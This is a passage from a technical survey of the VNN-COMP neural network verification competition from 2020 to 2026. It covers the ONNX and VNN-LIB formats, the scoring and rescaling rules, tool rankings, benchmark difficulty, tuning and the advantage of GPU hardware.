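Input splitting, the method BaBSB uses, produced the most consistent pattern. In Bunel and colleagues' tests, BaBSB came first on ACAS Xu but fell behind on images, and in König's it solved the fewest MNIST instances. Testing it on only one kind of network would have given a misleading impression of its strength.

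## What the annual competition has found, 2020 to 2026

α,β-CROWN has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021, most recently in July 2026. Unlike in the comparative surveys, where researchers set up other people's verifiers, each team prepares and tunes its own tool, and the organisers then run all the tools on the same instances.

The competition began in 2020. The organisers introduced standard file formats and hardware in 2021 and a fully automated evaluation in 2022. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of benchmarks (sets of related instances) grew from 20 to 30, and the number of tools grew from 8 to 13.

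### ONNX networks and VNN-LIB specifications

Each network comes as an ONNX file, which lists its operations and weights in a format most machine-learning software can read. Each specification comes as a VNN-LIB file, which describes the counterexamples to look for. For the property y ≤ 2.5 on the worked network, the file would contain the limits on x1 and x2 and the condition y ≥ 2.5. A tool that answers "sat" must also supply an input that meets these conditions. For the robustness of a digit classifier, the file lists nine alternatives, one for each wrong digit, and a counterexample has to satisfy only one of them.

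The first version of VNN-LIB was a subset of SMT-LIB, the usual input language of SMT solvers. It had no precise grammar or shared parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. It also could not express some properties, such as those that compare two networks or involve running one network on two inputs.

Benchmark designers got around these limits by changing the networks. LinearizeNN tests whether a controller for a taxiing aircraft stays close to a linear approximation. Its conditions relate the outputs to the inputs, so its designers added connections that copy the inputs into the output layer. The designers of ml4acopf, a benchmark about electricity grids, built sines and cosines into the network because the specification could not contain them.

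VNN-LIB 2.0, which Ladner and colleagues date to 2026, has a formal grammar and strict typing, and allows non-linear operations and several networks in one specification. Parsers exist for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. In the 2026 competition, 26 of the 30 benchmarks were available in both the old and new versions of the format, and four only in the new one. Six of the 13 tools solved at least one instance from those four. α,β-CROWN solved all 200 instances, Vibecheck 187 and PyRAT 139. PyRAT's developers attribute its result to their zonotopes, which track how several inputs and networks relate to each other.

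### Machines, points and votes

Every team chooses one of three cloud machines that cost about the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, another has 32 cores and an A10G GPU, and the third has 8 cores and a V100 GPU. A benchmark's designers set a time limit for each instance. These limits should total no more than six hours per benchmark, although two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026.

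A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. Speed within the time limit has earned no extra points since 2024, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

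The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark:

benchmark score = 100 × (tool's points) / (highest points of any tool)

A negative total counts as zero, and a tool's final score is the sum over all benchmarks. Each benchmark therefore has the same weight, however many instances it contains. In 2026, SafeNLP, which tests sentence classifiers, had 1,080 instances, while cersyve, which tests safety certificates for control systems, had 12. One correct answer on cersyve counted 90 times as much as one on SafeNLP.

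Participants vote on the benchmarks. Those that get votes from at least half of the participants form the regular track, and any others that get at least one vote form an extended track with its own ranking. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks and the extended track had six.

### Placings from 2024 to 2026

The maximum score in the regular track was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

| Tool | Main approach | 2024 place | 2025 place and score | 2026 place and score |
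|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Branch and bound with fast bounds | 1 | 1 (1,566.9) | 1 (2,344.0) |
| Vibecheck | Mixture of methods | – | – | 2 (2,278.6) |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 2 | 3 (1,228.4) | 3 (1,813.6) |
| NeuralSAT | Boolean search with fast bounds | 8 | 2 (1,430.2) | 4 (1,725.5) |
| NNV | Star sets | 5 | 5 (796.4) | 5 (1,149.5) |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 7 | 4 (987.2) | 6 (1,055.5) |
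| Bright | Branch and bound with fast bounds | – | – | 7 (1,000.5) |
| n2v | Star sets | – | – | 8 (984.5) |
| SuperSimple | Fast bounds without splitting | – | – | 9 (665.3) |
| ACT | Branch and bound | – | – | 10 (650.3) |
| nnenum | Star sets with faster enclosures | 4 | 6 (740.3) | 11 (489.3) |
| SobolBox | Sampling and local optimisation | – | 7 (593.3) | 12 (450.8) |
| Agate | Interval bounds with input splits | – | – | 13 (0) |
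| Marabou | Simplex and linear relaxations | 3 | – | – |
| NeVer2 | Star sets and symbolic bounds | 6 | – | – |

The 2024 column follows Brix and colleagues' list of participants, which puts NeuralSAT eighth, but the final scores for that year put it second. Some tools supplied counterexamples with missing or wrong output values, so the organisers calculated one ranking that penalised these and another that ignored them, which probably explains the difference. If so, PyRAT and Marabou may each have been a place lower in the final ranking.

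Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, came second in 2023 and third in the 2024 list. Neither it nor any other descendant of Reluplex took part in 2025 or 2026. The competition therefore provides no recent evidence on simplex-based verification, and Marabou's absence does not suggest that it would have done badly.

NeuralSAT's drop from second to fourth in 2026 is weak evidence against Boolean search. On SafeNLP it gave 963 correct answers, but the organisers counted another 86 as wrong, and the penalties reduced its benchmark score to zero. Most of the 86 were probably counterexamples that failed a stricter check introduced that year. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on those instances, it would have scored 89.2 on SafeNLP and finished just ahead of PyRAT. It also proved 1,639 properties across the regular track, compared with PyRAT's 1,586.

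Among the geometric tools, PyRAT has stayed near the top and NNV has come fifth three times in a row. nnenum fell from fourth to eleventh, but part of this decline seems to come from the program rather than from the star sets it uses. On MalBeWare, a benchmark of malware classifiers, nnenum solved 137 of 150 instances in 2025 but only 87 in 2026, while NNV, which also uses star sets, went from 53 to 136.

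The newcomer Vibecheck finished only 65 points behind the winner. Its developers, who also work on nnenum, built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU, so its result is not evidence for any one of these methods.

Agate's score of zero does not reflect its method. A late bug made its counterexamples invalid, and it received 955 penalties.

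### From 275 parameters to 138 million

The networks differ enormously in size, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard they are to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a quadrotor controller) | 275 | 6 |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| SafeNLP | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 |
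| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

LSNC-ReLU is the smallest of these, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of its instances in 2026, and the next best tool solved nine. The property requires stability over a region of states, and the time limits averaged 27 seconds.

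The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters, yet five tools solved every lattice instance. These networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. Lattice networks naturally consist of separate parallel paths, but many verifiers accept only ordinary layers, so the designer stacked the paths into one network and filled the gaps with zeros.

α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 instances, with an average limit of 20 minutes. In some of them only a single pixel may change, and in others all 150,528 input values may. The result therefore shows that a verifier can handle a network of this size, but not that it can prove robustness to large changes in the whole image.

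### Geometric tools on small and large inputs

The next table gives the number of instances each tool solved in 2026. A dash means the tool solved none, in some cases because it did not take part.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 186 | 184 | 177 | 183 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
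| Two-level lattice | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 31 | 20 | 14 |
| cersyve | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 80 | 80 | – | 8 | – | 9 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 137 | 119 | – | 105 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 136 | 110 | – | 90 | – |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | – | – | – |

On benchmarks with few inputs, the zonotope tools PyRAT and CORA nearly match the leaders, except on LSNC-ReLU. Tools based on star sets do well on ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN but fall behind on the lattice networks and cersyve, especially when the property holds. Of the 20 lattice properties that hold, CORA proved 19, NNV 8 and nnenum 3. The lattice and cersyve benchmarks use large input sets, on which exact star sets split more often. The cersyve input sets cover all the states the system can be in.

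On image networks, the geometric tools do much worse. PyRAT solved about three-quarters as many CIFAR-100 instances as α,β-CROWN, and CORA solved none. NNV solved 105, though star sets alone might have solved fewer, because NNV also has a statistical method that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Even on ACAS Xu, tools with similar scores can differ greatly in speed. The property holds in all of the first 45 instances, which presumably apply property 1 to each network. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each. nnenum took between 1 and 78 seconds, and NNV usually took about 20 seconds or more and failed to finish one.

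A tool can score highly on a benchmark with few inputs without proving its results. SobolBox got full marks on LinearizeNN and the lattice networks in 2026 by sampling inputs, searching for extreme outputs near the best samples, and reporting that a property holds if the range it found contains no violation. This is not a proof, because the real range may be wider.

### Instances that are too easy or too hard

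Nine tools solved every LinearizeNN instance in 2026, and seven solved every instance of a benchmark on predicting wear in aircraft parts. Such benchmarks no longer distinguish between the strongest tools. On the traffic-sign classifiers, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool for finding benchmarks that have become too easy. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting the problem into subproblems. In the regular track it solved 1,551 of 3,373 instances, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. The more elaborate methods therefore help mainly in proving that properties hold.

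ReluSplitter, from the university group behind NeuralSAT, makes existing instances harder. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, while the network still computes the same function. The worked network can show the effect. For x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, z1 lies between 0 and 1.5, so neuron 1 is active and h1 = z1. The same value results from two new neurons:

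h1 = ReLU(z1 − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − z1) + 0.75

The inputs to both new neurons range from −0.75 to 0.75, so both neurons are unstable. The true maximum of y is still 2, but the upper bound from the triangle relaxation rises from exactly 2 to 2.375. A verifier that could prove y ≤ 2.2 immediately before the change now has to split or find tighter bounds.

The 2026 benchmark applied ReluSplitter to instances from ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers, and included the originals for comparison. Rewritten instances had three times the originals' time limit. The results separated the mid-ranked tools well: NeuralSAT and ACT solved 108 of 120 instances, PyRAT 94, Bright 82 and NNV 57. But α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 120, so the benchmark could not rank them against each other. The added difficulty is also artificial, and a tool could remove some of it by recognising neurons that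 can be merged.

Another new benchmark is difficult because its networks were trained to be robust. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, had run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. He chose 60 instances, including 18 that had timed out and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. This selection put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because some instances were chosen for being hard for it, whether or not other verifiers would find them hard. It still solved the most, with 38, followed by Vibecheck with 33, NeuralSAT with 20 and PyRAT with 16.

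### Missing benchmarks count as zero

A tool's total score depends on how many kinds of network it supports as well as how many instances it solves. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, so its team entered 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Bright scored 1,000.5 points on those 11 and PyRAT scored 995.4, but Bright came seventh overall, more than 800 points behind PyRAT. For a user with an ordinary ReLU network, results on similar benchmarks are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking.

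A similar explanation partly accounts for CORA's score. Its team did not enter seven of the benchmarks, but on four others, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, CORA took part and solved no instances.

Rescaling also means that one tool's results can change another's score. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark on vision transformers, a more complicated type of image network. α,β-CROWN proved 123 and scored 61.5 points, but would have scored 100 without ACT in the competition. No tool found a counterexample to any of these properties, so the results cannot show whether ACT's proofs were correct.

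The same thing happened in 2025, when NNV reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples that contradicted at least 19 of them, but its score on that benchmark still fell to 67.9. Kaulen and colleagues also scored the results under a second rule that tolerated small rounding errors in counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN reached the maximum of 1,600 under that rule.

### Tuning and familiar benchmarks

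Teams can choose different settings for each benchmark, and NNV's developers even vary the sequence of methods. The competition therefore measures what developers can achieve with their own tools. Other users may get much worse results, as the NeuralSAT team did when it ran α,β-CROWN with default settings.

Teams also know most of the benchmarks in advance. Of the 24 in the 2026 regular track, 23 had appeared in some form in 2025. The 2025 organisers required teams to fix their settings before the final instances became public, which makes it harder to tune a verifier to individual images. The rule does not make tuning harder on ACAS Xu, where the networks and properties are the same every year.

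The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and LSNC-ReLU. For some of them, it removed instances that a basic version of CROWN could solve. PyRAT averaged 54 points on these seven benchmarks and 84 on the other 17, which could mean that the seven suit bound propagation or that they are harder. α,β-CROWN had no advantage over Vibecheck on the seven, scoring 644 points in total to Vibecheck's 646.

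Competitors also help run the event. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report belong to competing teams. Others can check the scores because the evaluation is automated and the result files are public. In 2026 the organisers published the evaluation platform, so a team can now reproduce the competition's procedure on its own server.

### Machines with a GPU

The equal-cost rule lets teams choose their hardware, but it favours methods that can make good use of a GPU. For the same price, a team can have either 64 processor cores or 32 cores and a GPU. A method that runs only on processor cores gains at most a factor of two from the extra cores, while bound propagation can gain far more from the GPU.

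The rankings have also shifted toward tools run on GPU machines. In 2024, the tools ranked second to fifth (PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and NNV) all used the machine without a GPU. In 2025, PyRAT came third on that machine. In 2026, the top eight all used a GPU machine, and the best tool without one was SuperSimple in ninth place. Some of this change is due to teams switching machines. PyRAT moved to a GPU machine in 2026 and stayed third, and NNV runs most of its methods on the CPU even when a GPU is available.

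### Comparing one year with another

A tool can solve more instances from one year to the next without having improved. On CIFAR-100, NeuralSAT solved 112 instances in 2025 and 137 in 2026, although both years' reports list the same version of its code. If that listing is correct, the increase came from a different selection of images or from other changes in the set-up. α,β-CROWN's count rose from 129 to 160 and PyRAT's from 86 to 119, so easier images may explain part of their gains too.

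Ladner and colleagues propose adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. They also want to reduce tuning, test soundness more rigorously and let tools process instances in batches. In the longer term, they would like to require any tool that reports that a property holds to supply a proof that another program can check.
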